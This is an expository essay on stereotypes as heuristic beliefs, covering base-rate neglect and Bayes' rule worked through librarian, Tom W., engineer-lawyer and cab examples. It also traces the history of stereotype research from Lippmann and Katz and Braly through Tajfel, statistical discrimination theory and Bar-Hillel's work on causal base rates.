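# Stereotypes as heuristic beliefs: representativeness, base-rate neglect and the step from group patterns to individual expectations

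## Predicting a person from a group, and the early idea of stereotypes as shortcuts

A stereotype is a belief about how common a trait is in a group, which someone uses to form expectations about the group's members. It may be accurate or inaccurate. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018) use a similarly neutral definition in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, because they think research, not the definition, should settle whether stereotypes are false or related to prejudice.

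Many psychologists think that stereotypes work as heuristics, which are simple procedures for answering hard questions approximately, usually by using only part of the relevant information. On one version of this view, people expect a member of a group to have whatever trait best distinguishes the group from others, even when most members lack it. The idea draws on work that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began publishing in the early 1970s. They used the term "representativeness" for people's tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it fits their image of a category.

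### Librarians and farmers

Suppose a town has 20 librarians and 400 farmers. Of the librarians 40% are shy, and of the farmers 10%.

| | Shy | Not shy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Farmers | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 48 | 372 | 420 |

Of these 420 people, 48 are shy, and 8 of those are librarians, so the chance that a shy person is a librarian is 8 in 48, or 17%. The chance that a librarian is shy is 8 in 20, or 40%, because the same eight people are now counted out of the 20 librarians rather than the 48 shy people. If the town had 800 farmers instead of 400, the first figure would drop to 9%, but the second would stay at 40%, since the number of farmers doesn't affect how many librarians are shy.

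The inference from trait to group depends on the base rate, which is how common a category is in the relevant population before anyone knows anything about the particular case. The base rate of librarians is 20 in 420, a little under 5%. It also depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Shyness has a probability of 40% if the person is a librarian and 10% if the person is a farmer, so the ratio is 4. Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, combines the two most simply when one writes it in odds:

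odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Without the information about shyness, the odds that the person is a librarian rather than a farmer are 20 to 400, or 1 to 20. Shyness multiplies these odds by 4, giving 4 to 20, or 1 to 5, which is one chance in six, the same 17% as before. Shyness is good evidence because it more than triples the probability that the person is a librarian, but the person is still probably a farmer. Answering "librarian" because the description fits is base-rate neglect, which means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires when other evidence is available.

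Predicting a trait from a group carries a different risk, which is assuming that most members have a trait because it is more common in their group than in another. Librarians are four times as likely as farmers to be shy, yet most librarians are not shy. Shyness is still a diagnostic trait of librarians, meaning that it is more common among them than in another group and so helps to tell the two apart, whether or not most librarians have it. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) gives the real example of the Irish, who are pictured as red-headed although only about 10% of them are. Red hair is a good clue that someone is Irish, but a guess that an Irish person has red hair would usually be wrong.

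A trait is diagnostic of a group only relative to a comparison group. If the librarians are compared with a group of archivists, half of whom are shy, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 0.8. Shyness then counts slightly against someone being a librarian, even though the proportion of librarians who are shy is the same.

The comparison group is easy to confuse with the reference class, the population whose frequencies one applies to a case. In a 1983 sentence that Bordalo and colleagues quote, Tversky and Kahneman wrote "reference class" where they meant the comparison group. The 17% holds for a person drawn at random from all 420. Suppose instead that the meeting takes place in the town library, where all 20 librarians are at work and 10 farmers, no shyer than other farmers, are borrowing books. The odds before the evidence are now 2 to 1 in favour of a librarian, and shyness raises them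 to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Bayes' rule gives the right answer for either population but doesn't determine which one to use. A real person belongs to many populations, so a librarian may also be over sixty, a member of the amateur theatre and an auctioneer, and the share of shy people will differ in each of those groups.

### Lippmann's pictures

The American journalist Walter Lippmann brought the word "stereotype" into the study of social opinion. Until then it had been a printer's term for a cast metal plate. In *Public Opinion*, Lippmann (1922) examined how citizens form views about events they never see and people they never meet. Later writers took the phrase "the pictures in our heads" from the title of the book's opening chapter, *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*.

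Lippmann argued that people need shortcuts because seeing everything freshly and in detail is exhausting, and in a busy life nobody has time for it. With friends and close associates, there is no substitute for knowing the individual. With everyone else, people notice one trait that marks a familiar type and fill in the rest from what they already believe about that type. If they see that a man is an agitator, and they think agitators are a certain sort of person, they conclude that he is that sort of person. This combines the two inferences in the librarian table, first from a trait to a group and then from the group to its other supposed traits, and each step can be wrong. Lippmann still thought that the world was regular enough for stereotypes to be useful and that life would be poorer without them, so he did not call for people to give them up. He thought it mattered which stereotypes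 people had and how lightly they held them.

One of Lippmann's examples is close to the theory that economists set out in 2016. A reporter attends a radical meeting, knowing beforehand that such gatherings attract long-haired men and short-haired women. There are two bobbed heads and four beards in the hall, and the reporter describes a bobbed and bearded audience. The link between radical politics and hair is real but weak, and Lippmann comments that "to the hurried observer a slight connection is enough". The reporter has described the whole audience by traits that only a few people in the hall have, but that are even less common outside it.

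Lippmann's evidence was weaker than the examples. In the book, he retells a staged incident at a psychology congress in Göttingen, where a clown burst into the hall chased by an armed man, the two fought, a shot went off and both ran out, all within twenty seconds. Forty witnesses wrote reports. Only one got fewer than 20% of the principal facts wrong, and thirteen got more than half of them wrong. Lippmann argued that the witnesses had seen their stereotype of a brawl. That may be true, but nobody had recorded beforehand what they thought a brawl was like, so the errors could equally have come from surprise, the speed of the incident and poor memory.

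Lippmann thought that stereotypes also defend a person's position in society. In the next chapter of *Public Opinion*, he writes that a pattern of stereotypes is "not merely a short cut" but also a guarantee of self-respect, which is why people react to a challenge as if to an attack. People who meet a counterexample, and have some interest in keeping their beliefs, call it the exception that proves the rule, find fault with the witness, or forget it. Lippmann thus explained stereotypes both as a way to save effort and as a defence of one's position, and later researchers treated these explanations as rivals.

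### Checklists and personalities

In an early attempt to measure stereotypes, Rice (1926), in *Stereotypes*, used nine portraits from a Boston newspaper to show that people had ideas about how various social types look. The participants were 258 students at Dartmouth College and, for comparison, 31 members of a farmers' association in Vermont. Rice suspected that people judged the portraits mostly by superficial signs, such as a man's haircut or the way he wore his collar and tie.

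The method that lasted came from Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly's *Racial Stereotypes of One Hundred College Students* (1933). They gave Princeton undergraduates a list of 84 adjectives and asked them to pick those that seemed typical of each of ten national and ethnic groups, then mark the five most typical. The students agreed strikingly, even about groups that many of them must have had little experience with. For instance, about 78% chose "scientifically-minded" for Germans.

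That 78% is a share of students, though, not of Germans. A student who ticked the adjective might have believed that nearly all Germans were scientifically minded, or that 15% were and only 5% of other people. The librarian table separates these two kinds of belief, but the word "typical" covers both. A checklist like this can show that people share a stereotype but not how common they think the trait is, so researchers can't check the answers against the facts. According to Jussim and colleagues, the first study to properly test the accuracy of stereotypes appeared only in 1978, after most psychologists had assumed for half a century that stereotypes were inaccurate.

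Meanwhile, the most influential explanation of prejudice was based on personality rather than on saving mental effort. Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford published *The Authoritarian Personality* in 1950, with the Holocaust in mind. From questionnaires and long interviews, they concluded that a child with harsh, status-anxious parents learns to suppress anger at them, and as an adult turns it on groups that are weaker or that convention condemns. On this account, a hostile stereotype is a symptom of that anger and gives it a target and a justification, so there is little point in asking what information the person has used or left out.

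One problem with the theory was that its original questionnaire counted agreement with any item as authoritarian, so people inclined to agree with everything scored high. A larger problem was that prejudice can be spread evenly through a population. If most students in a class choose the same adjectives, their individual childhoods are an unlikely cause. In 1958 the social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew found that white students in South Africa were much more prejudiced against Black people than Americans were, but did not have the higher authoritarianism scores that the theory would predict. Bordalo and colleagues add that hostility does not explain the content of many stereotypes well. Some are fairly accurate (the Dutch are tall), some are flattering, and some reverse within a few generations: Americans commonly thought of Jews as uneducated at the start of the twentieth century and as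 high achievers at its end. Hostility is still a good candidate for explaining why people cling to some stereotypes and not others, and why stereotypes about mistreated groups are so often insulting.

### Categorisation as ordinary thinking

The Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport moved the explanation towards everyday thought in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He held that people cannot think without categories, and that once they have a category they prejudge whatever they place in it, whether a chair, a dog or a stranger. *Allport*, a textbook chapter from Bay Path University, summarises the resulting view that prejudice combines erroneous generalisation with hostility, and that both are natural capacities of the human mind. Only generalisation is a matter of reasoning, but Allport always kept hostility in his account. He defined a stereotype as an exaggerated belief that goes with a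 category and serves to justify how people behave towards its members, which is closer to Lippmann's fortress than to his shortcut. Nelson's *Origin and Maintenance of Stereotypes and Prejudice* attributes the focus on the cognitive half mostly to later researchers, who treated stereotyping as the way people with limited mental capacity reach an answer that is good enough.

If categorization alone causes exaggeration, the exaggeration should appear even when people have no feelings about the categories. Henri Tajfel, a Polish-born social psychologist working in Britain, tested this with A. L. Wilkes in 1963, using lines on cards. Participants estimated the lengths of eight lines, each about 5% longer than the one before. Some participants saw the four shorter lines labeled A and the four longer ones labeled B. Others saw the lines without labels or with randomly assigned labels. Foroni and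 Rothbart (2011) describe the question as whether the labels would make lines within a class look more alike and lines on either side of the boundary look more different.

The second effect appeared. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *Memory-Based Judgments About Multiple Categories*, give the average estimates:

| | True length | Control conditions | Labels that matched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shorter lines | 17.48 cm | 17.76 cm | 17.29 cm |
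| Four longer lines | 21.23 cm | 22.20 cm | 22.63 cm |
| Gap | 3.75 cm | 4.44 cm | 5.34 cm |

Participants overestimated the gap even without helpful labels. With the labels, the estimated gap grew by another 0.9 cm, or about a fifth. It is less clear whether the lines within each class also came to look more alike. Tajfel and Wilkes mention signs of this in their abstract as people gained experience with the labels, but Krueger and Clement reviewed the results and found that differences within a class were no smaller than in the control conditions.

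Other researchers had difficulty repeating the result with lines on cards. Corneille and colleagues (2002), in *On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation*, did repeat it, with Belgian and American participants, and found a probable reason for the failures. The labels had a stronger effect when participants answered in the less familiar unit, inches for Belgians and centimetres for Americans. People seem to rely on a category more when they are unsure of what they are judging, which fits the idea of a shortcut fairly well.

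Krueger and Clement found a related effect when they asked 177 students at Brown University to estimate average temperatures in Providence, Rhode Island, for 48 days of the year. The weather changes gradually and the months are only a convention, but the students overestimated the difference between days in neighbouring months and underestimated it between days in the same month. A second experiment showed that the whole effect came from underestimating differences within months. The students moved their estimate for each day towards what was typical of its month, which also created the apparent jump between months. The claim that categories exaggerate differences may therefore describe more than one process, and the line experiment does not show which of them is at work when the categories are groups of people.

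The direction of inference matters here too. In the line experiment, anyone who knew a line's length could tell without error whether it was an A or a B, but someone who knew only that it was an A could do no better than guess the average length of the A lines, and would usually be somewhat off. Krueger and Clement point out that earlier writers on the subject had assumed the direction made no difference.

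Six years after the experiment, Tajfel (1969) drew the social conclusion in *Cognitive aspects of prejudice*. The essay set out to explain prejudice by the ordinary, adaptive thinking of normal people rather than by the evolutionary past of the species or unconscious motives. Tajfel claimed that this approach was more economical, more credible and easier to test. His explanation had three parts. The first is categorisation, which sharpens the differences between groups. The second is assimilation, which here means a child's absorption of the surrounding society's opinion of particular groups, not the blurring of lines within a class. The third is the search for coherence: people want an explanation when circumstances change, and the supposed character of a group makes a convenient one. Only the first part rests on anything like the line experiment, and without the second the theory could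 not explain which groups people look down on. Still, the cognitive approach spread. By 1995, Brown's textbook *Prejudice* could cover the limitations of the personality approach in one chapter and begin the next with categorisation as "a fundamental process" (Brown, 1995).

### The employer who makes no mistakes

Economists came to study group-based expectations by asking why employers might pay equally able workers differently. Gary Becker argued in 1957 that some employers dislike hiring members of a certain group. Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973 showed that the same outcome can arise without any such dislike. In what economists call statistical discrimination, an employer who cannot observe a worker's productivity directly uses the worker's group as a clue to it.

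Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets out Phelps's version. The employer has a noisy signal about the applicant, say a test score, and knows the average productivity of the applicant's group. The best estimate of the applicant's productivity is a weighted average:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

where w = (variance of productivity within the group) ÷ (that variance + variance of the test's error)

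Suppose two applicants both score 70, one from a group with an average of 60 and the other from a group with an average of 50. If the test's error varies as much as productivity does, w is one half, and the employer expects 65 from the first applicant and 60 from the second. With a much better test, where w is 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68, and with a perfect test both are 70. The score is individuating information, a fact about the particular person rather than the person's groups, and the more accurate it is, the less the group should count.

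Equal scores can also lead to different estimates when two groups have the same average. Suppose both groups average 60, but the test is less reliable for one of them, so w is 0.5 for that group and 0.9 for the other. An applicant who scores 70 gets an estimate of 65 in the first group and 69 in the second, while a score of 50 leads to estimates of 55 and 51. The less reliable test therefore hurts high scorers and helps low scorers, but these differences cancel out across all applicants. For this reason, Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain objected in 1977 that Phelps had not described economic discrimination.

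In Arrow's version, the employer's belief helps create the difference it describes. Onuchic explains the mechanism with a later model by Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. Workers decide whether to pay for training, which costs both groups the same on average, and employers see only an imperfect sign of who has trained. If employers expect few members of one group to have trained, they give less weight to good signs from that group. Training then benefits that group less, fewer of its members train, and the employers turn out to be right. If employers and workers had started from a better expectation, it too would have proved correct, and both would have been better off. A stereotype can therefore be accurate without reflecting any difference that existed before people acted on it.

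Some critics think these theories excuse discrimination, because the employer in Phelps's model only draws the efficient conclusion from the available information. Onuchic answers that Arrow's outcome is an inefficient failure of coordination, and that the theories barely explain why employers sort people by one trait rather than another.

The more serious limitation for the study of stereotypes is that the employer in Phelps's model takes no shortcut. The employer combines the group average, the spread within the group, the score and the score's reliability, and weights each correctly. Bordalo and colleagues object that a theory of rational expectations cannot explain why stereotypes are so often wrong, and economists have since built models in which employers hold false beliefs. In the librarian table, a rational observer who hears only that someone is a librarian puts the chance of shyness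 at 40%, and so expects that the person is probably not shy. If people who know the same figures confidently expect a shy librarian, neither hostility nor correct statistics can explain their error.

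## Prediction by resemblance: the experiments of 1972 to 1982

In the 1960s most psychologists who studied judgement thought that people handled probability fairly well. Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments in 1967 and compared the mind to an intuitive statistician (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021). The main fault researchers had found was that people were too cautious with new evidence, changing their estimates in the right direction but not by enough. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, suspected that people were not doing the statistics even roughly.

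They set out their alternative in 1972 in *Subjective Probability*. They defined an event or sample as representative to the degree that it resembles its parent population in essential characteristics and reflects the salient features of the process that generated it. People then judge how probable something is by how representative it is.

Coin tosses illustrate both halves of the definition. Any particular sequence of six tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 64. Yet *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports that people think H-T-H-T-T-H is more likely than H-H-H-H-T-H, which has too many heads to look typical of a fair coin. They also think it is more likely than H-H-H-T-T-T, which has equal numbers of heads and tails but doesn't look random.

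Resemblance does not reflect some things that affect probability, such as sample size. Tversky and Kahneman described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Of 95 undergraduates, 53 answered that the two would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the hospitals. The most common answer fits judgment by resemblance, because a day with 60% boys looks equally typical of either hospital. The right answer is the small hospital, with about 55 such days against 25, because the proportion of boys varies more in small samples.

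### Tom W.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, applied the idea to predictions about people. The resemblance here is between a person and a stereotype, such as the popular picture of an engineer.

They wrote a sketch of an imaginary student called Tom W. He is intelligent but not truly creative, likes order and tidy systems, and writes dull prose with the odd corny pun or touch of science fiction. He wants to be competent and has little sympathy for other people, though he has a deep moral sense.

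Three groups then answered different questions about nine fields of graduate study. The first group, of 69 people, estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each field, without seeing the sketch. The second group, of 65 people, ranked the fields by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. The third group, of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Kahneman and Tversky told this group that a psychologist had written the sketch in Tom's last year of high school, using projective tests, in which a person interprets inkblots or other ambiguous material.

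| Field | Estimated share of students | Mean rank for similarity | Mean rank for likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
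| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The rankings for similarity and likelihood correlate at .97, where 1 would be a perfect match. Likelihood and estimated base rate correlate at −.65, so the psychology students tended to think Tom was more likely to be in a small field than in a large one.

Much of that negative correlation came from the sketch of Tom, which Kahneman designed to fit small fields well and the largest ones badly, as he explained in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). When he and Tversky ran a similar experiment with five other sketches, the correlation between likelihood and similarity stayed between .88 and .96. The correlation between likelihood and base rate ranged from −.35 to .62, depending on whether the sketch suited a small field or a large one. People therefore seem to take little notice of how common an outcome is, rather than to prefer rare outcomes.

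More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, although humanities and education had about three times as many students by the estimates in the table. Their judgment could be right if the sketch were more than three times as likely to be true of a computer science student. But the sketch would also have to be accurate, and these students had little faith in such sketches. They estimated that predictions from projective tests would name the right field in 23% of cases, compared with 53% for predictions from high-school students' own accounts of their interests and plans. By the estimates in the table, always guessing humanities and education without using the tests would be right 20% of the time.

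Weak evidence should change a prediction less because an unreliable description could be written whatever the person is like. Suppose, with invented figures, that Tom's sketch is true of 8% of computer science students and 1% of humanities and education students, and that when psychologists misjudge a student, they write this sketch 2% of the time, whatever the student's field. The prior odds of computer science against humanities and education are 7 to 20.

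| Share of students whom psychologists judge correctly | Likelihood ratio | Chance of computer science rather than humanities and education |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0 | 74% |
| Half | 3.3 | 54% |
| One in ten | 1.4 | 32% |
| None | 1.0 | 26% |

If the sketch is worthless, the prediction depends only on the relative sizes of the fields, much as the employer in Phelps's model relies on the group average.

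The psychology students might have distrusted projective tests in general but found this particular sketch convincing. The experiment with five sketches partly addresses this possibility, because Kahneman and Tversky told the participants how accurate such predictions were. The sketches described ninth-grade boys, supposedly after an interview with a counsellor. One group of 55 heard that students like themselves got 55% of these cases right, and another group of 50 heard 27%. The second group should have moved its rankings towards the larger fields, but its average correlation with base rate was .16, only slightly above the first group's .13. The second group was less confident, giving its first choices an average probability of 56%, compared with 70% in the first group, but 56% is still about twice the success rate it had heard.

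The same participants could use base rates when they had no other information. When they learned only that a student called Don was now in graduate school, the correlation between judged likelihood and base rate was .74.

In an earlier version of *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) also report telling the psychology students that Tom W. was in fact training to teach disabled children. Only 24% of the students mentioned the obvious explanation, that the old sketch was wrong. Most explained his choice by something in the sketch, such as his deep moral sense, or suggested that he needed to be around people he considered inferior.

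### Engineers and lawyers

In the Tom W. experiment, participants had to supply the base rates from their own knowledge. For a stricter test, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rates. They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each, and that the form contained five of these descriptions, chosen at random. Another 86 people got the same five descriptions but were told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Participants estimated the probability that each person described was an engineer or, on half of the forms, a lawyer. They could earn a bonus for estimates close to those of an expert panel.

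One description was of Jack, a conservative and careful 45-year-old who has no interest in politics and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Nobody knows exactly how much more often such a description is true of engineers than of lawyers, but the design makes that unnecessary. If R is the likelihood ratio for the description, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of engineer with 70 engineers = (70/30) × R

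odds of engineer with 30 engineers = (30/70) × R

Dividing one line by the other removes R and leaves (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 49/9, or 5.44. However people judge Jack's description, the odds they give that he is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the group told there were 70 engineers as in the group told there were 30. If the 30-engineer group puts the probability at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the 70-engineer group should put it at 84%. If the 30-engineer group puts it at 20%, the 70-engineer group should put it at 58%.

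The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% with 30 engineers and 55% with 70. The difference was statistically significant, so people gave the base rate some weight, but far too little.

One of the five descriptions was written to give no clue to whether the man was an engineer or a lawyer. It said that Dick was 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. The right answers were therefore 30% in one group and 70% in the other, but the median answer in both was 50%. When asked about a man drawn at random, with no description, people correctly answered 30% and 70%. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people respond differently to worthless evidence than to no evidence.

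They did not expect this to happen everywhere. They expected extreme base rates to have some effect even when people had clear stereotypes to go by. They also expected people to use base rates for questions such as whether a student will win a fellowship, where winners and losers are just people above and below a cutoff and people have no picture of a typical winner.

One objection is that the figure of 5.44 holds only for descriptions drawn at random. The participants had only the experimenters' word that these were, and it was untrue. Both groups got the same five descriptions, and Kahneman and Tversky had made up at least one of them for the experiment. Anyone who suspected this had no reason to rely on the 30 or the 70. The mention of a highly accurate expert panel may also have suggested that the answer was in the descriptions. Participants' answers about Dick don't settle whether the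 objection is right, because a person who distrusts the draw and learns nothing from the description would also answer 50%.

In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) tested this objection. Some participants drew the descriptions themselves, while others only read that the draw had been random. The first group's answers were closer to Bayes' rule than to base-rate neglect, while the second group's were closer to neglect. In a second experiment, participants predicted the results of football matches, where they were used to combining a team's record with the latest score. Their predictions were about as good as those given by Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer (1991) later argued that the right distinctions can make such errors "disappear, reappear, or even invert".

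Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that even people who drew the descriptions themselves had relied too heavily on them. Distrust of the draw probably explains a good part of the 1973 result, but some neglect of base rates remains without it. People also have some sense of when a base rate applies. In *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* (2022), participants used base rates more often when they were valid information than when they were not, though they still relied on them in 26% of the problems where they were not valid.

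### Grades, officers and pilots

The rest of the 1973 paper is about predicting quantities. If people predict by resemblance, an impressive description should lead them to expect an equally impressive result, even when the description is weak evidence. They would behave like an employer who sets w to 1 in Phelps's formula and takes a noisy test score at face value.

In two studies, participants read counsellors' descriptions of new college students. Some judged how each description compared with those of the rest of the class, and others predicted where the student's grades would rank at the end of the year. The predictions were almost as spread out as the evaluations, although they should have stayed closer to the middle of the class because much can happen in a year. The standard deviation was 24.0 percentile points for predictions and 25.7 for evaluations when the descriptions were short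 lists of adjectives, and 21.4 and 22.2 when they were longer reports.

Another study gave three groups the same ten percentile scores and asked them to predict grade point averages. The first group learned that the scores ranked students by their grades, so its members only had to convert percentiles into averages. The second group thought the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which a person's results could vary considerably with sleep and mood. The third thought they came from a test of humour that was only loosely related to grades.

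| What the scores measured | Standard deviation of predicted grade averages |
|---|---|
| Standing in grades | 0.91 |
| Mental concentration | 0.87 |
| Sense of humour | 0.69 |

Predictions from the unreliable concentration test were about as extreme as a straight conversion. Participants predicted more cautiously from humour scores, though still not cautiously enough. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people see concentration as a form of academic ability, so a high score on one looks like a high score on the other, while humour does not resemble grades in this way.

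Expertise did not remove the problem. Assessors on the Israeli army's officer selection board predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates. They knew that their predictions had a correlation of only about .2 to .4 with the results, yet the predictions were about as widely spread as the real grades, except that they predicted failure too rarely. The psychology graduate students made a similar mistake when asked to give a range for the true IQ of someone who had scored 140 on a test with random error. Such a high score probably includes some good luck, so the range should extend further below 140 than above it, but 73 of the 108 students placed it evenly around 140.

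People who don't expect this return towards the average, known as regression to the mean, tend to invent causes for it. Instructors at a flight school noticed that pilots usually did worse after praise for an excellent manoeuvre, and concluded that praise was harmful. But a more ordinary performance normally follows an exceptional one, whatever the instructor says. None of the graduate students thought of this explanation when Kahneman and Tversky gave them the case.

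The paper also reports that people are most confident when the evidence is consistent. Participants predicted grades from pairs of aptitude tests, each an equally good predictor on its own. They were more confident with two closely correlated tests than with two unrelated ones, even though a second test adds less information when it mostly repeats the first. A sketch in which every detail fits the same stereotype could easily make people more confident in the same way.

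### Steve the librarian, and later repetitions

The most familiar illustration of the theory comes from the 1974 article. A former neighbour describes Steve as shy, withdrawn and helpful, with little interest in people or the real world, "a meek and tidy soul" who needs order and loves detail. The reader has to judge whether Steve is a farmer, a salesman, an airline pilot, a librarian or a physician. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge this by how closely Steve resembles the stereotype of a librarian, and that the resemblance is unaffected by the fact that farmers far outnumber librarians. They gave no results for Steve but relied on the Tom W. experiment, in which people had ranked fields of study in almost the same order by likelihood as by similarity.

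Clarkson and Paruk (2026), in *Medical student syndrome*, asked 112 medical students whether Steve was more likely to be a librarian or a farmer, and 46 (41%) chose the farmer. Most chose the librarian, as the theory predicts, but the majority was not large, since guessing would have produced an even split. The majority may also have been right. Clarkson and Paruk mention that the United States had about five times as many farmers as librarians when Tversky and Kahneman wrote. The librarian is therefore the better answer if the description is more than five times as likely to be true of a librarian as of a farmer, and nobody has measured whether it is. The 1973 experiments avoided this problem by asking people how much they trusted the sketches, or by changing the base rate while keeping the sketch the same.

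The Tom W. ranking has held up well. In *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, Dingledine (2018) gave the sketch, with the name changed to Chris, to 43 researchers and students in basic science departments at Emory University. He had expected scientists to be more objective, but they put the nine fields in nearly the same order as the participants of 1973. Two thirds of them thought Chris more likely to be in library science than in business administration, which employs about 64 times as many people. He did not ask how large they thought each field was or how much they trusted the sketch, so some may not have known the fields' relative sizes.

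Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, planned a fuller test that would repeat all seven studies from the 1973 paper with participants in the United States. They knew of no earlier attempt to repeat the whole set. Their plan contains only simulated data in place of results.

### The cab problem

Kahneman and Tversky also devised a problem that included no personality description. A city has two cab companies, and 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. One night a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident, and a witness identifies it as Green. Tests show that in similar light the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants had to estimate the chance that the cab was Green.

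The answer is easiest to see with 100 cabs.

| | Witness would say Green | Witness would say Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green cabs | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Blue cabs | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The witness would call 29 of the cabs Green, and 12 of those really are, so the chance that the cab was Green is 12 in 29, or 41%. Although the witness is usually right, there are so many Blue cabs that mistakes about them outnumber correct sightings of Green ones.

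In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) gave the problem to 52 people. The median answer was 80%, which 36% of them gave, and only about one in ten came close to 41%. Most participants in her research were applicants to the Hebrew University who answered such questions in their entrance exam, so they had good reason to try hard. In earlier studies, about 350 people had worked on variations that reordered the facts, changed the percentages or had the witness name the larger company. The typical answer was still based only on the witness. Don Lyon and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between written arguments, one of which correctly explained why both facts mattered, and half of the participants chose the argument that only the witness mattered.

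A more recent study suggests the difficulty persists. In *Too much or too little information* (2022), 168 people answered several questions modelled on the cab problem. Eight used Bayes' rule correctly, and 53 did not take it into account at all.

The original theory has trouble explaining these results. People neglect the base rate just as they did with Tom W., even though there is no stereotype of a Green cab for the evidence to resemble. One possible reason is that they learn that the witness is right about 80% of Green cabs and take this to mean that 80% of the cabs the witness calls Green are Green. Someone could reverse the inference in the same way with the shy librarians. In a later review, *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, Bar-Hillel argued that neglecting base rates and judging by representativeness are conceptually distinct. Resemblance may explain how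 people judge how well a sketch fits a computer science student, but it doesn't explain why they then ignore the base rate.

### Base rates that look like causes

Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore base rates because they think them irrelevant. In her view, people rank information by how relevant it seems and disregard all but the most relevant, combining two facts only if both seem about equally relevant. When she changed the cab problem so that two witnesses disagreed, one right 80% of the time and the other 70%, nearly everyone gave an answer between 50% and 60%, about halfway between what each witness's report implied. The participants could evidently combine two uncertain facts, though they still ignored the base rate.

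People usually see information about a particular case as more relevant than information about a population, but Bar-Hillel found that they neglected base rates even when both facts were about populations. She told 37 people that 80% of adults aged 25 to 35 were married and that suicide was three times as common among single people as among married people. She then asked how many of 100 suicides in that age group were of single people. The odds are 20 × 3 to 80, or 60 to 80, which gives about 43 in 100. The median answer was 75, which would be right only if there were as many single people as married ones. She suggested that the difference in suicide rates seems to show that something about being single leads to suicide, while the proportion of married people seems a mere statistic.

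If that is right, people should use a base rate when it looks like a cause. Icek Ajzen tested this in 1977 by asking people to judge whether a student had passed an exam, given a short description of the student. Some participants learned what proportion of the class had passed, which indicates how hard the exam was. Others learned that a researcher had put together a sample with the same proportion of passes, so the proportion was no guide to the exam's difficulty. The proportion influenced the first group's judgments much more. Ajzen concluded that people rely on information they see as causally related to the outcome and disregard other information, even when it is valid.

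Bar-Hillel got a similar result by changing the story of the cab problem and keeping its numbers. A pumping station has two motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right four times out of five points to the more reliable motor. The probability that this motor is at fault is again 41%, and this time the median answer among 39 people was 40%. Unlike the number of cabs in a city, a record of breakdowns sounds like a fact about the individual machine.

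But the effect varied across the five stories of this kind that Bar-Hillel tried. Median answers ranged from 38% to 75%, and in three of the stories the most common answer was still 80%. A median near 41% also doesn't show that many people reasoned correctly, since answers to the motor problem were scattered and many people may just have picked a number between 15 and 80.

People also gave the base rate more weight when the other evidence looked less causal. In another version, the victim heard an intercom in the cab but did not see the cab, and 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have intercoms. The likelihood ratio is 4, the same as for the original witness, but the median answer fell to 48%.

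People looking for causes can also see one where there is none. Bar-Hillel told people that 80% of adults report dreaming, and that in close to 70% of married couples both partners dream or neither does. Chance alone would produce about the same figure, because both partners would dream in 64% of randomly matched couples and neither would in 4%. A non-dreamer's husband therefore has the usual 20% chance of being a non-dreamer, but the typical answer was 70%. People apparently took the figure for couples as a sign that dreamers tend to marry dreamers and non-dreamers tend to marry non-dreamers.

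In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1982), Tversky and Kahneman applied the distinction to the cab problem. They called a base rate causal if it suggests a factor that would produce the outcome, and incidental if it doesn't. In the causal version of the problem, the two companies are about the same size, but cabs from one of them are involved in 85% of the accidents. A witness says that the cab came from the other company. Bayes' rule still gives a 41% chance that the witness is right. The median answer dropped from 80% to 60%, so people now used the base rate, but not enough.

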